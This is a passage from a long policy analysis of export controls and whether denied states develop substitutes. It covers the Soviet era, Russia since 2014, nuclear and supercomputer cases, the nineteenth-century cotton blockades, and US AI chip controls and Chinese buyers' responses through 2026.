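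| Who estimated | Period | What they compared | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain | 1978 | Electronics | 2–5 years |
| US Defense Department | Mid-1970s to mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 10–12 years, falling to 4–6 |
| US intelligence | 1983 | Technology for future weapons | About 5 years, and up to 15 in some areas of computing |
| Roald Sagdeev | 1994, looking back | Computers and microelectronics | 15 years |

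Mountain and the Defense Department can hardly have been describing the same gap, since Mountain's highest figure is half the department's lowest for only a few years earlier. Both also had an interest in the answer. Mountain was defending controls he had run, while the department wanted to show how much harm the leaks had done. Most importantly, each figure measures the whole American lead, and nobody has isolated the part that CoCom caused. The economist Philip Hanson, who studied Soviet acquisition of Western technology in detail, said only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development.

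Marks is much more confident that export controls helped win the Cold War. He points out that Russia in 1989 looked to visitors like America in the early 1950s. But a planned economy that served its consumers badly could have looked that way without an embargo.

The Soviet lag in computing also harmed Soviet forces less than one would expect from the figures. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* explains that Soviet designers tended to avoid complex weapons that depended on computers, although the agency expected competition with the West to change this. In 1985 the Pentagon rated Soviet technology in tanks, artillery, anti-tank weapons and surface-to-air missiles as roughly equal to the West's or slightly better. Its 1988 assessment, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says*, was similar, but gave the United States a sizable lead in data processing,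 microelectronics and stealth. American planners meant to use that lead to build cruise missiles and self-guided bombs that could offset the Soviet advantage in numbers. The effect of denying the Soviet Union such technology was therefore becoming more important just as the Cold War ended.

### Denial or poor absorption?

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) argue that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it needed but fell behind because its economy could not absorb it. Installing a new machine interrupted production and could make a factory manager miss his output quota, while no competitor would take his customers if he kept the old one. Factories also had few direct links with suppliers in other industries, so managers had trouble finding unfamiliar parts or materials. Engineers took years to copy a Western production line, and by then Western firms had moved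 on to newer technology.

The Soviet chemical industry provides good evidence for this view, because Western firms sold it equipment openly. Hanson found that these imports led to more imports instead of self-sufficiency. In one case, Soviet plant managers made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve to specify both hands and three anticlockwise turns. The Office of the Secretary of Defense also blamed weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation for Soviet dependence. It thought Soviet basic science was sound but that the country struggled to get devices into mass production.

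Soviet chipmakers advanced by copying Western technology, but the method had limits. The CIA believed that the Soviet Union had used thousands of pieces of Western equipment, acquired in the late 1970s, to build a modern microelectronics industry. One Soviet microprocessor was a modified copy of Intel's 8080A, and Soviet engineers kept the American part number to avoid confusion. The Pentagon expected copying to become less useful because an engineer copying a newer chip would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections and master the processes used to make it. Copying also committed Soviet designers to following American choices a few years late. In this respect, the acceleration effect was weaker than the growth in Soviet chip production suggests.

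But a country can use a machine without being able to make one. The Leningrad shipyard could cut better propellers with a Toshiba milling machine without knowing how to build it, and a Soviet weapons laboratory could have run nuclear calculations on an American supercomputer even if no Soviet factory could copy it. In 1974 President Nixon approved a ban on selling the largest computers to communist countries. According to Weiss, who had led the study behind the ban, Soviet spies never obtained a supercomputer design and Soviet engineers could not build one themselves. Poor absorption explains why the Soviet Union could not build a supercomputer, but it went without one because the ban stopped it from buying American machines.

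Denial can also make technology harder to absorb, because a legitimate buyer usually gets training, spare parts and help from the maker's engineers, while a thief may get only a blueprint. *Hard Then, Harder Now* itself describes the Soviet military as reasonably good at innovation, because it had first claim on money, equipment and scientists. Weak incentives therefore explain less about the arms industry, which CoCom was trying to restrict, than about the rest of the economy. Lind and Mastanduno are probably right that Soviet industry would have trailed the West even without an embargo. Their argument is less convincing for particular machines that Soviet arms makers could have used immediately. It also gives a sender little reason to expect China to fall behind, since Lind and Mastanduno consider China much better at absorbing technology.

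### Partial controls on Russia, 2014–22

CoCom closed in 1994, and for two decades Russia could buy most Western technology. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union stopped new arms sales, restricted exports of dual-use goods to Russian military users and limited exports of equipment for some kinds of oil exploration. The European Union let companies complete existing contracts. Russian firms could still buy ordinary commercial chips, many of which also work in missiles.

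Ukraine imposed one of the most damaging controls when it stopped supplying gas turbines for Russian warships. Russia had planned six Admiral Grigorovich-class frigates but had engines for only three, and it later sold two of the unfinished ships to India. A Russian manufacturer developed a replacement turbine, but the first frigate to use Russian-built engines did not join the fleet until December 2023, more than nine years after the cutoff. The cutoff set Russian shipbuilding back by years, but it also led Russia to develop an engine industry it had lacked. Ukraine gave up trade that might have restrained both sides, a loss that Mayer and colleagues tried to estimate.

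The Russian government also launched a broad drive to replace imports, but it had much less success with chips. Russian firms designed the Baikal and Elbrus processors, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the advanced versions. Russia's own factories were well over a decade behind, so the programme replaced foreign designs but still depended on foreign production. When Taiwan joined the new controls in 2022, Russia lost access to TSMC's factories.

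### Cost, quality and quantity since 2022

The United States and its allies restricted far more goods when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The US government required licences for a wide range of chips, computers and aircraft parts, refused most applications, and used the foreign direct product rule to cover foreign-made goods too. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that such controls could harm adversaries and "even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities".

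Russia turned to third countries for restricted electronics, and China and Hong Kong became its main route. Ukrainian investigators have repeatedly found Western-designed chips in the wreckage of Russian missiles and drones, including some made after the controls began. *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites American officials who say that Chinese and Russian buyers can set up a shell company within days, while investigators may need years to uncover it. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so outsiders estimate its chip imports from other countries' records and incomplete customs data.

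Controls can raise the price of chips sharply without making a weapon much more expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile costs $1 million and contains $20,000 worth of imported chips. If evading the controls triples the price of the chips, the missile costs $1.04 million, a 4 percent increase that a government at war will pay. The same tripling would hurt a Russian company building a large data centre, because chips make up much of the cost.

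The effect on quality could matter more. If the factory has to use older or unreliable parts and the failure rate rises from 10 to 20 percent, 80 of every 100 missiles will work instead of 90. A missing component, even a cheap one, can also stop a production line. These losses are hard to observe from outside, because launch counts leave out the missiles that the factory could not finish and the better ones it might have designed.

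Russia is making more weapons than it did before the war. Ukrainian and Western officials put its missile output well above the pre-war level, and in 2025 it launched more long-range drones at Ukraine than in any earlier year of the war. On one night that September, it sent about 800 drones and decoys, by Ukraine's count. Export controls have not left Russia without weapons, but the increase does not show that they had no effect, because Russia also raised military spending sharply, added shifts at its arms factories and began making an Iranian drone designed around cheap commercial parts. Without controls, the same effort might have produced more or better weapons.

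Eight years of partial controls prepared Russia unevenly for the full ones. Russia made the most progress where supply had stopped, as with ship turbines. Its chip factories lagged because weapons makers could still buy better foreign chips. During those years Russia also built up the stocks of cruise and ballistic missiles, containing foreign electronics, that it fired at Ukraine in 2022. For the states that imposed the controls, the continued chip sales were probably a worse consequence of staging them than anything Russia learned to make for itself.

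## When have states denied a technology built it themselves?

Russia needed more than nine years to replace Ukraine's ship turbines, but some states seem to have replaced denied technology much faster. In June 2016 China had the world's fastest supercomputer, 16 months after the United States restricted sales of Intel processors to leading Chinese computing centres. Much of the popular case for the acceleration effect rests on stories like this, but most omit when the work began, and nearly all omit the states that tried and gave up.

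### Five substitutes and their dates

The table compares five well-known cases. The fourth column counts from the refusal to the first working substitute.

| Programme | What the supplier withheld | Work already under way | Time to a substitute | How good it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, power reactors | Canadian help, from May 1974 | Reactors under construction in Rajasthan and near Madras | About 7 years | Reliable enough to copy, but small |
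| Pakistan, bomb material | A French plant for extracting plutonium, 1978 | Uranium enrichment, from about 1974 | 7 or 8 years | Crude, but sufficient for weapons |
| India, supercomputers | A top-range American Cray, about 1987 | A parallel computer at an aerospace laboratory, 1986 | About 4 years | Fast on paper, much slower in use |
| India, cryogenic rocket engine | Russian know-how, 1993 | Studies from 1982, then a small test engine | About 20 years | Close to the Russian engine |
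| China, supercomputers | Intel processors, 2015 | Chinese Sunway processors, in use by 2011 | 16 months | First in the world on the standard test, weak on memory |

In every case, the state began work before it was refused the technology. The refusal may still have increased funding and urgency, but it can't be the cause of the whole programme.

China's supercomputers are the most cited example and probably the weakest. In February 2015 the US Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List, which stopped Intel from supplying an upgrade to Tianhe-2, then the world's fastest computer. Sunway TaihuLight, built by a different organisation, took first place sixteen months later. That is hardly enough time to design a processor and build a computer around it, and TaihuLight's 40,960 Chinese processors came from a family that had already powered a large machine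 in Jinan in 2011. TaihuLight was also slower than Tianhe-2 on a test that depends heavily on moving data in and out of memory.

Tianhe-2 is a better test. Its builders, at China's National University of Defense Technology, had planned the upgrade for 2015. They kept the Intel main processors they already had but designed their own accelerator instead of using Intel's, and the upgraded machine appeared in the world ranking in 2018. Its measured speed rose from 34 to 61 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). The refusal seems to have delayed the upgrade by two or three years, after which they no longer needed Intel's accelerator.

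The United States refused to sell India the Cray supercomputer it wanted but sold it a smaller one for weather forecasting. The Indian government set up a computing centre, C-DAC, in 1988, and its engineers delivered the PARAM 8000 in 1991. Its 256 processors could in theory do a billion calculations a second, but in practice they sustained 100 to 200 million, roughly the peak speed of one processor in the Cray family India had asked for. The PARAM's processors were British, and later models used American ones because India could still buy them. Indian engineers therefore became good at assembling supercomputers without learning to make the chips.

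India took about 20 years to develop its own cryogenic rocket engine, which burns liquid hydrogen and oxygen stored at extremely low temperatures. It wanted the engine to lift heavy satellites, and in 1991 a Russian agency agreed to sell it engines and teach its engineers to make them. The United States objected that the know-how could help missile programmes and imposed sanctions on both sides in 1992. Russia withdrew the know-how in 1993 but still supplied seven finished rocket stages. India approved its own engine project in 1994, failed on the first flight in April 2010 and succeeded in January 2014. The Russian stages kept the launcher flying in the meantime and gave Indian engineers a working model, but they probably also made the project less urgent.

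### Reactors and centrifuges

India made its 1974 bomb with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada stopped its nuclear help within days, but it couldn't take the reactor back, and India ran it until 2010. The cutoff harmed India's electricity generation more than its plutonium production. Indian engineers had to finish the second Rajasthan reactor themselves, and it entered commercial service in 1981. India then spent two decades building reactors of about 200 megawatts, while Canada moved on to units roughly four times as large. In 1984, Indian planners aimed for 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but the country reached less than 3,000. Shortages of money and of heavy water, which these reactors need, explain part of the shortfall, and the embargo contributed to the heavy water shortage.

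India did not test again until 1998, but that delay is weak evidence of how well export controls worked. India still had its plutonium. Its leaders disagreed about whether they wanted a nuclear arsenal, and in 1995 they called off a test after American satellites detected the preparations.

Pakistan's substitute for the French plant was uranium enrichment, a different route to the bomb. The plant was meant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel, whereas enrichment involved spinning uranium as a gas in centrifuges. *Tracking the technology*, published by Nuclear Engineering International, describes Pakistan's programme as partly based on technology stolen from Urenco, a European enrichment company. The metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch contractor and saw secret centrifuge designs in 1974. The article suggests that Pakistan may have concentrated on enrichment because the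 United States was pressing other countries not to help it with plutonium. The dates only partly support this, because Pakistan had begun enrichment work, and Khan had returned home, before American pressure on the French sale peaked in 1976 and before France withdrew in 1978.

Each centrifuge in the designs Khan saw could perform two to five separative work units (a measure of enrichment effort) a year. A simple uranium bomb takes about 5,000 units, so 1,000 to 2,500 machines running well could supply one bomb a year. A commercial company could not have stayed in business with such centrifuges, but Pakistan needed only a small quantity of highly enriched uranium, which had no market price. It had enough uranium for a weapon by the mid-1980s.

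### Programmes that stopped

Successful cases alone can't show how often states build a technology they were denied. Libya bought centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. South Korea dropped its purchase of a French plutonium plant in 1976 under American pressure and did not build a bomb by other means.

Burr recounts in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* that Washington ruled in 1954 against Brazil's attempt to buy centrifuges from West Germany, and that the United States and its allies placed the technology under secrecy controls in 1960. Brazil reportedly received a few experimental German machines anyway, but they were evidently not enough for it to enrich uranium. It did not announce that it could do so until 1987, after a new programme that began in the late 1970s. Its civilian government shut down the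 military side of the work in 1990.

Volpe (2015), in *Proliferation Persuasion*, finds that even states with the technology to make bomb material have tended to delay or forgo the weapon. A state can therefore develop the technology its suppliers denied it without building the weapon they feared. Studies of whether export controls accelerate development need to specify whether they mean development of the technology or of the weapon.

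### Do supply controls keep nuclear weapons rare?

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that export controls can no longer stop states from making centrifuges, because nearly all states could now build them without foreign help or controlled parts. The basic machine dates from the 1960s, and ordinary manufacturing is now good enough to produce it. Kemp draws on the history of centrifuge programmes in 20 countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he adds that more than a dozen countries developed the technology independently, and that the technical barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. Secret plants are also very hard to detect, so he wants governments to address the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

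A contractor warned American officials early on that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a gas centrifuge plant, though it would need outside help to do so quickly. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes the contractor's study.

Iran's slow progress suggests that foreign supply still mattered. Its programme started with foreign blueprints and components, and had been running secretly for more than 15 years when outsiders revealed it in 2002, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Pakistan, which also had foreign designs but could still buy widely in Europe, took about 11 years from the start of its enrichment work to produce enough material for a bomb. The two countries also differed in many other ways, including how badly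 their leaders wanted a weapon.

This kind of delay is central to political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch's argument in *Frustration and Delay* (2019). She argues that supply controls have much of their effect indirectly, by pushing states onto slower and more difficult routes. Her later book, *Nuclear Decisions*, treats a weapons programme as a series of choices to speed up or slow down, which leaders make as obstacles and information change. A longer programme gives them more opportunities to choose differently.

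An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a government has a 5 percent chance each year of abandoning its programme because of a new leader, a new alliance or a budget crisis. If the bomb takes eight years to build, the programme has a 66 percent chance of lasting long enough to finish it. If controls stretch that to 16 years, the chance falls to 44 percent. The controls would prevent some bombs without making any impossible to build. The argument is weaker because leaders rarely record why they gave up, and a refusal could make some more determined.

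Kemp and Koch disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kemp accepts that weak institutions held back Libya and possibly Iraq, and that technology barriers can make such weaknesses worse. His argument is strongest for a competent state with plenty of time, while Koch's is strongest for a state whose government might change its mind.

The record is harder to interpret because the controls changed over time. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) traces the Nuclear Suppliers Group, through which exporting states coordinate their rules, to the aftermath of India's 1974 nuclear test. But Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, uses newly released archives to argue that the group was incomplete until the 1990s. Pakistan therefore built its centrifuges while the controls still had large gaps. Its success is stronger evidence against weak controls than against the tighter ones that followed.

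In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) partly credits export controls, along with international inspections, remote monitoring, serial numbers and rules on how states use and dispose of nuclear material. This is reasonable, but it doesn't separate the effect of export controls from other causes. Many states also had American protection, signed a treaty renouncing the weapons, or never had much reason to want them. If Kemp is right that most of the states that mastered centrifuges did not go on to build a bomb, motives must explain much of the low number.

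### Uranium and AI chips

Nuclear controls have become a model for controlling AI chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium", since both are physical, hard to make and essential to the final product. Sellers would need a licence naming each chip's recipient, inspectors would check that chips stayed where their owners declared them, and officials would verify the disposal of old ones. The paper also argues that export controls have helped make catastrophes from weapons of mass destruction rare.

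This part of the strategy is mainly meant to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, which is much easier than holding back a large industrial power. A terrorist group can't respond to export controls by building its own chip industry, so controls could work well against it while having a mixed effect on China.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that submitted to international safeguards on AI development could import advanced chips, and others could not. A target state could therefore regain supply by accepting the safeguards. Belfield notes that each dual-use nuclear item under the suppliers' rules has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on a single company. He also argues that chips are hard to stockpile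 usefully because new generations soon make them uncompetitive.

He concedes that controls encourage smuggling, AI methods that need less compute, and domestic chipmaking, though in September 2024 he thought an independent supply chain was years or even decades away. The two technologies differ mainly in whether a state can stop improving them. Pakistan could stop improving its centrifuges once it had enough uranium for a bomb, since a bomb made with poor machines still works. A state competing in AI has to keep up with a rival whose chips keep improving, so denial can go on hurting it after it has built a substitute. But it also has a large civilian market to fund the next attempt, which Pakistan's enrichment plant never had.

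*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which Belfield co-wrote, identifies another limit of the comparison with nuclear weapons. They have no obvious equivalent to publishing a model's weights, since someone who obtains a bomb design still needs the uranium. Inspectors also check compliance with nuclear rules, whereas Ansari cautions that chip controls include no such check after a sale.

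### Two experiments with cotton

Individual cases never show what a country would have done if trade had stayed open. Two nineteenth-century wars provide better evidence because they cut off supplies for reasons largely unrelated to the industries affected, and disrupted some producers more than others.

During the Napoleonic Wars, France tried to keep British goods out of continental Europe. Smugglers still brought in cotton yarn, but crossing the Channel directly became so difficult that much of the trade went through southern Europe instead. The cost of reaching northern France rose more for British sellers than the cost of reaching the south. In *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, Juhász (2018) compared each region's mechanical spinning capacity in 1803, before the blockade, with its capacity in 1812, near the blockade's end. She measured protection by the increase in a region's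 effective distance to London.

Regions with more protection, measured by how much their trade costs rose, built more spinning capacity. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of that rise predicts extra capacity per person about equal to the average for all regions at the end of the blockade.

The better-protected regions still had more mechanised spinning decades later, and they had higher industrial output per person into the second half of the nineteenth century, though not later. Juhász (2015), an earlier draft, also found higher labour productivity in those regions' spinning firms. Juhász (2014) reported that France and Belgium, both inside the empire during the wars, had larger spinning industries in 1850 than continental countries without that protection.

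This is good evidence that losing a foreign competitor can establish an industry, but it doesn't show that France as a whole gained. The study compares regions, so some of the northern growth may have come at the south's expense, and French buyers paid more for yarn. France also had a head start, with an old hand-spinning trade and some experience of British machines, which had reached France despite Britain's ban on exporting them. Juhász told the American Economic Association (2017) that arguments for protecting young industries "really only work for countries not at the technology frontier". She also thought multinational firms can now move people and technology more easily, so a country may catch up faster without protection.

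In the second experiment, Britain lost an input instead of a competing product. Before the American Civil War, the southern states grew about three-quarters of Britain's cotton. The Union's naval blockade cut that supply to almost nothing by 1862. British mills turned to Indian cotton, which had shorter fibres, carried more dirt and was harder to prepare for spinning. In *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015), the economist Walker Hanlon used British patents to study how inventors responded.

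Patents surged for machines that opened, cleaned and prepared cotton, the steps where Indian cotton caused the most trouble. The supply of Indian cotton also rose relative to American cotton, which should have lowered its relative price. But Hanlon found that its relative price recovered to the pre-war level as the new machines came into use, because mills had found ways to get more out of it.

Britain had an exceptionally strong textile-machinery industry, yet by the end of 1862 the cotton shortage caused by the blockade had left nearly half a million people in the cotton districts dependent on relief. The new machines helped Britain make better use of the inferior cotton it could still buy, but it never learned to grow its own. Chinese AI developers with slower chips have a similar incentive to get more out of them.

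### When a substitute is likely

Of the four conditions these histories suggest, the most important is probably a large home market, at least for goods that improve with repeated production. French spinners could sell yarn to millions of people, whereas India's heavy rocket flew only a handful of times in its first decade, so its engineers had few engines to build and learn from. Governments can make up for a small market by paying whatever a weapon costs, as Pakistan did, but that works better for a small quantity of uranium than for millions of chips.

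Existing skills matter almost as much, and they help explain why states have so often started work on a technology before being denied it. A state whose engineers understand the technology will usually already have a project that a frightened government can expand. Libya had the money and the drawings but lacked engineers with the necessary skills.

The third condition, and the one a sender can change most directly, is access to inputs. C-DAC could build a supercomputer quickly because Britain sold it processors, and the inventors Hanlon studied needed Indian cotton to work on. If a sender bans the finished good but leaves its parts and tools on sale, the target's industry has both a reason to make the good and the means to do so. Banning the tools too slows the programme, but it also gives the target a reason to start making tools.

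The final condition is that protection lasts long enough for domestic producers to improve. After peace came in 1815, France kept out most foreign cotton yarn, so its mills did not immediately face British competition. Staged controls make it hard to predict how long protection will last. When a sender loosens a control, its exporters can win back customers and leave a new domestic producer with too few orders. But the target's government may keep buying at home as insurance, as in the earlier investment example, and the sender's changes of policy give it a good reason to do so.

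## How were the controls on AI chips tightened and loosened, and how did buyers respond?

The United States tightened its controls on chips for China from 2019 to April 2025, mostly loosened them until January 2026, and tightened them again that November. Chinese buyers ordered ahead of deadlines, switched to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall under the limits, and rented computers in other countries. When the United States began approving sales again, few chips arrived, partly because the Chinese government was by then discouraging companies from buying them.

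| Date | What the United States did | How buyers responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Put Huawei on the Entity List, with temporary licences to support existing networks and phones | Huawei's inventories grew 73 percent in a year |
| May–August 2020 | Extended the controls to foreign-made chips for Huawei | Huawei collected what chips it could before mid-September |
| October 2022 | Restricted AI chips and chipmaking tools for all of China | Switched to Nvidia's A800 and H800 |
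| October 2023 | Redrew the limits to catch those chips | Switched to the weaker H20 and rented more computing abroad |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more tools | Had already stocked up on both |
| January–May 2025 | Published a worldwide licensing framework, then declined to enforce it | Went on renting in South-East Asia |
| April–August 2025 | Required licences for the H20, then agreed to grant them for a share of revenue | Rushed to order beforehand, but met discouragement from Beijing afterwards |
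| December 2025–January 2026 | Opened sales of the H200, with case-by-case review | Sought 3.4 million chips and received very few |
| November 2026 | Required licences for overseas data centres serving Chinese firms, and for chips going to five more countries | Too early to tell |

### Huawei buys time

The temporary licence of May 2019 lasted 90 days, and BIS renewed it repeatedly until August 2020. It let suppliers keep Huawei's existing networks and phones working but did not cover parts for new products. Huawei still got those parts because the listing did not apply to many goods made outside the United States. The American memory maker Micron resumed some shipments within weeks, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC kept making chips to Huawei's designs.

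Huawei used the time to build up stocks. Its inventories rose from 96.5 billion yuan at the end of 2018 to 167.4 billion (about $24 billion) a year later. Its revenue rose only 19 percent over the same period, so ordinary growth explains only some of the increase.

In May 2020 BIS used the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign factories from making Huawei's chips with American tools. Factories had until 14 September to ship chips they had already started, so Huawei had four months to collect them. In August BIS extended the rule to chips that other companies had designed. Huawei's stocks delayed the damage, but its revenue fell by almost 29 percent in 2021, partly because it had sold Honor and partly because it could not get enough chips for its phones.

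### Chips designed to fit the limits

The October 2022 rule restricted AI chips that had both a speed rating of at least 4,800 and a data link to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. BIS calculates the speed rating by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia slowed the link to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. It later made the H800 from its newer H100 in the same way. Each modified chip was almost as fast on its own as the original. Slower links matter most when thousands of chips train one model together, and engineers can partly work around them.

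A year later BIS dropped the link condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under the controls. The new rule was due to take effect on 17 November (BIS, 2023), but on 23 October officials told Nvidia that the restrictions on its chips applied immediately. Four Chinese internet companies had reportedly ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips by that August, but $4 billion worth were due in 2024, after the restrictions took effect, so ordering early did not help the companies get those chips.

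Nvidia then designed the H20, whose rating of about 2,370 was just under one of the new limits, which started at 2,400. The H20 had only about 15 percent of the H100's processing speed, but its faster memory made it good at running trained models. These redesigns weakened the controls' denial effect. They probably weakened the acceleration effect too, since a Chinese company that could legally buy an Nvidia chip had less reason to try a Chinese one.

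### Stocking up on memory and tools

The December 2024 rule restricted inputs for making chips. It added eight categories of controlled goods and revised eight others, covering high-bandwidth memory, chipmaking tools and related software (Covington, 2024). The rule took effect on 2 December, but companies had until the end of the month to comply for some items, according to Squire Patton Boggs.

Buyers had months of warning because the press had reported that summer that Washington was preparing to restrict memory. Huawei, Baidu and some Chinese start-ups were reportedly already stockpiling memory from Samsung. Chinese chip factories had also begun buying tools early. China's share of the Dutch toolmaker ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, and reached 49 percent in the first half of 2024. Part of the rise came from ASML catching up on old Chinese orders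 and from Chinese chipmakers expanding anyway.

### A worldwide ration that never began

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration published a framework for licensing AI chips worldwide. *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), by the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed, compares it to the Allies' rationing system in the First World War. Close allies would have almost unrestricted access, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo would have none. For each of the dozens of countries in between, including India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, the framework would cap the total processing power that companies without special approval could import. The firm warned that the caps had started a race among importers in each country for the available quota.

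Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule, but that BIS announced shortly before then that it would not enforce it. BIS offered no replacement, but it warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trained AI models for Chinese companies was a "red flag" for possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This left companies unsure whether ordinary commercial rentals were allowed, and BIS did not issue a general rule on them for another 18 months.

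### The H20 goes and comes back

Chinese companies expected the Trump administration to restrict the H20, and reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025. The administration imposed a licence requirement in April. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that financial quarter before shipments stopped, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion worth. As in 2023, buyers had ordered far more than they received.

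In July the administration said it would grant licences after all. Trump announced in August that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from the licensed sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected that this gave the government an incentive to approve exports that would improve Chinese AI, according to Semafor's *Republican China hawk dings Trump on chips* (2025). Chinese buyers now had to guess how much the US government wanted the revenue, as well as how much it feared China's computing power.

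Chinese buyers also had to consider their own government. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, which Nvidia denied. Officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip, and in September they reportedly told large technology firms to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had made for China. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025) reported that by December, Nvidia and AMD were seeking permission from both Washington and Beijing.

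### Nearly 900,000 approvals, very few deliveries

In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with 25 percent going to the US government. His reason, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales* (2025), was that the sales would keep American firms ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips. Eight months earlier his administration had restricted the H20. The H200's speed rating is about 15,800, more than six times the H20's.

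Moolenaar disputed Trump's reasoning, which media reports said relied partly on Huawei's claims about its own chips. In a letter described in The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump's decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*, Moolenaar wrote that Huawei owed the gains it claimed to a chip it had obtained illegally from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers through shell companies. He expected Huawei's next chip to be worse if the company had to depend on Chinese factories.

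The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures in November 2026. According to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and officials approved 879,000, or about 26 percent. Tencent's share was 150,000 chips, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's 4,000. The Pentagon lists all four as companies that support the Chinese military.

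Yet Reuters reported in May that about ten companies had clearance to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

These accounts are compatible because a licence only permits an exporter to ship up to a certain number of chips. The exporter must still meet the conditions and pay the fee, and the buyer must still want the chips and be able to import them. Exporters could therefore have delivered at most 879,000 chips under those licences, and they probably delivered a small fraction of that. The committee's figures don't show how many chips arrived.

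American conditions explain part of the gap, since Nvidia said the approvals came with strict terms. Delays at BIS were also a problem. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* reports that the bureau had high staff turnover and that Kessler insisted on examining nearly every application himself. But such delays hold up approvals more than deliveries under licences already granted.

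Beijing's reluctance better explains the missing deliveries. Trump's adviser David Sacks had said that China was rejecting the H200, and in January 2026 Chinese customs officials reportedly told import agents that the chip could not enter the country. Neither account shows how many sales Beijing stopped, or whether it meant to protect Chinese chipmakers, reduce dependence on America or improve its bargaining position.

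Actual demand was probably lower than 3.4 million chips, because a company that expects officials to cut its request has reason to ask for more than it needs. Requests for some of the other 2.5 million chips may still have been awaiting a decision when the period ended. Even so, the applications suggest that Chinese companies wanted many more American chips than their government wanted them to buy.

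They also had reason to doubt that the approvals would last. In December 2025, six senators had introduced a bill to refuse licences for at least 30 months for any chip more powerful than those already permitted. Roll Call (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January for a separate bill to require licences for certain AI chips.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

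The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If the central estimate is right, smugglers delivered more chips that year than Washington approved for Alibaba in the first half of 2026, and perhaps more than Chinese companies received under all the H200 licences. Forkast describes one smuggling network that handled $160 million of business between October 2024 and May 2025, or about 5,300 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. The US Justice Department broke up the network in December 2025.

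Renting computing time on advanced chips was easier, and for several years it appeared to be legal. The October 2023 rule barred companies from exporting these chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. It did not specify whether this covered a data centre that kept the chips and sold computing time to Chinese customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Guidance in June 2026 dealt with the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which already needed permission to buy the chips. Lawyers regarded the guidance mainly as a clarification, according to Liu's *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (2026).

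In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was a leading customer of the American cloud companies Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Much of the new capacity was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

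The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated in October 2026 that remote access would supply about 24 percent of China's total AI computing capacity by the end of the year. About three-quarters of this remote capacity was in South-East Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*. The institute expected the remote share to reach 31 percent by the end of 2027, but it made that forecast before the United States restricted rentals. Both percentages are uncertain because nobody has a full count of the chips inside China, and smuggling makes them harder to count.

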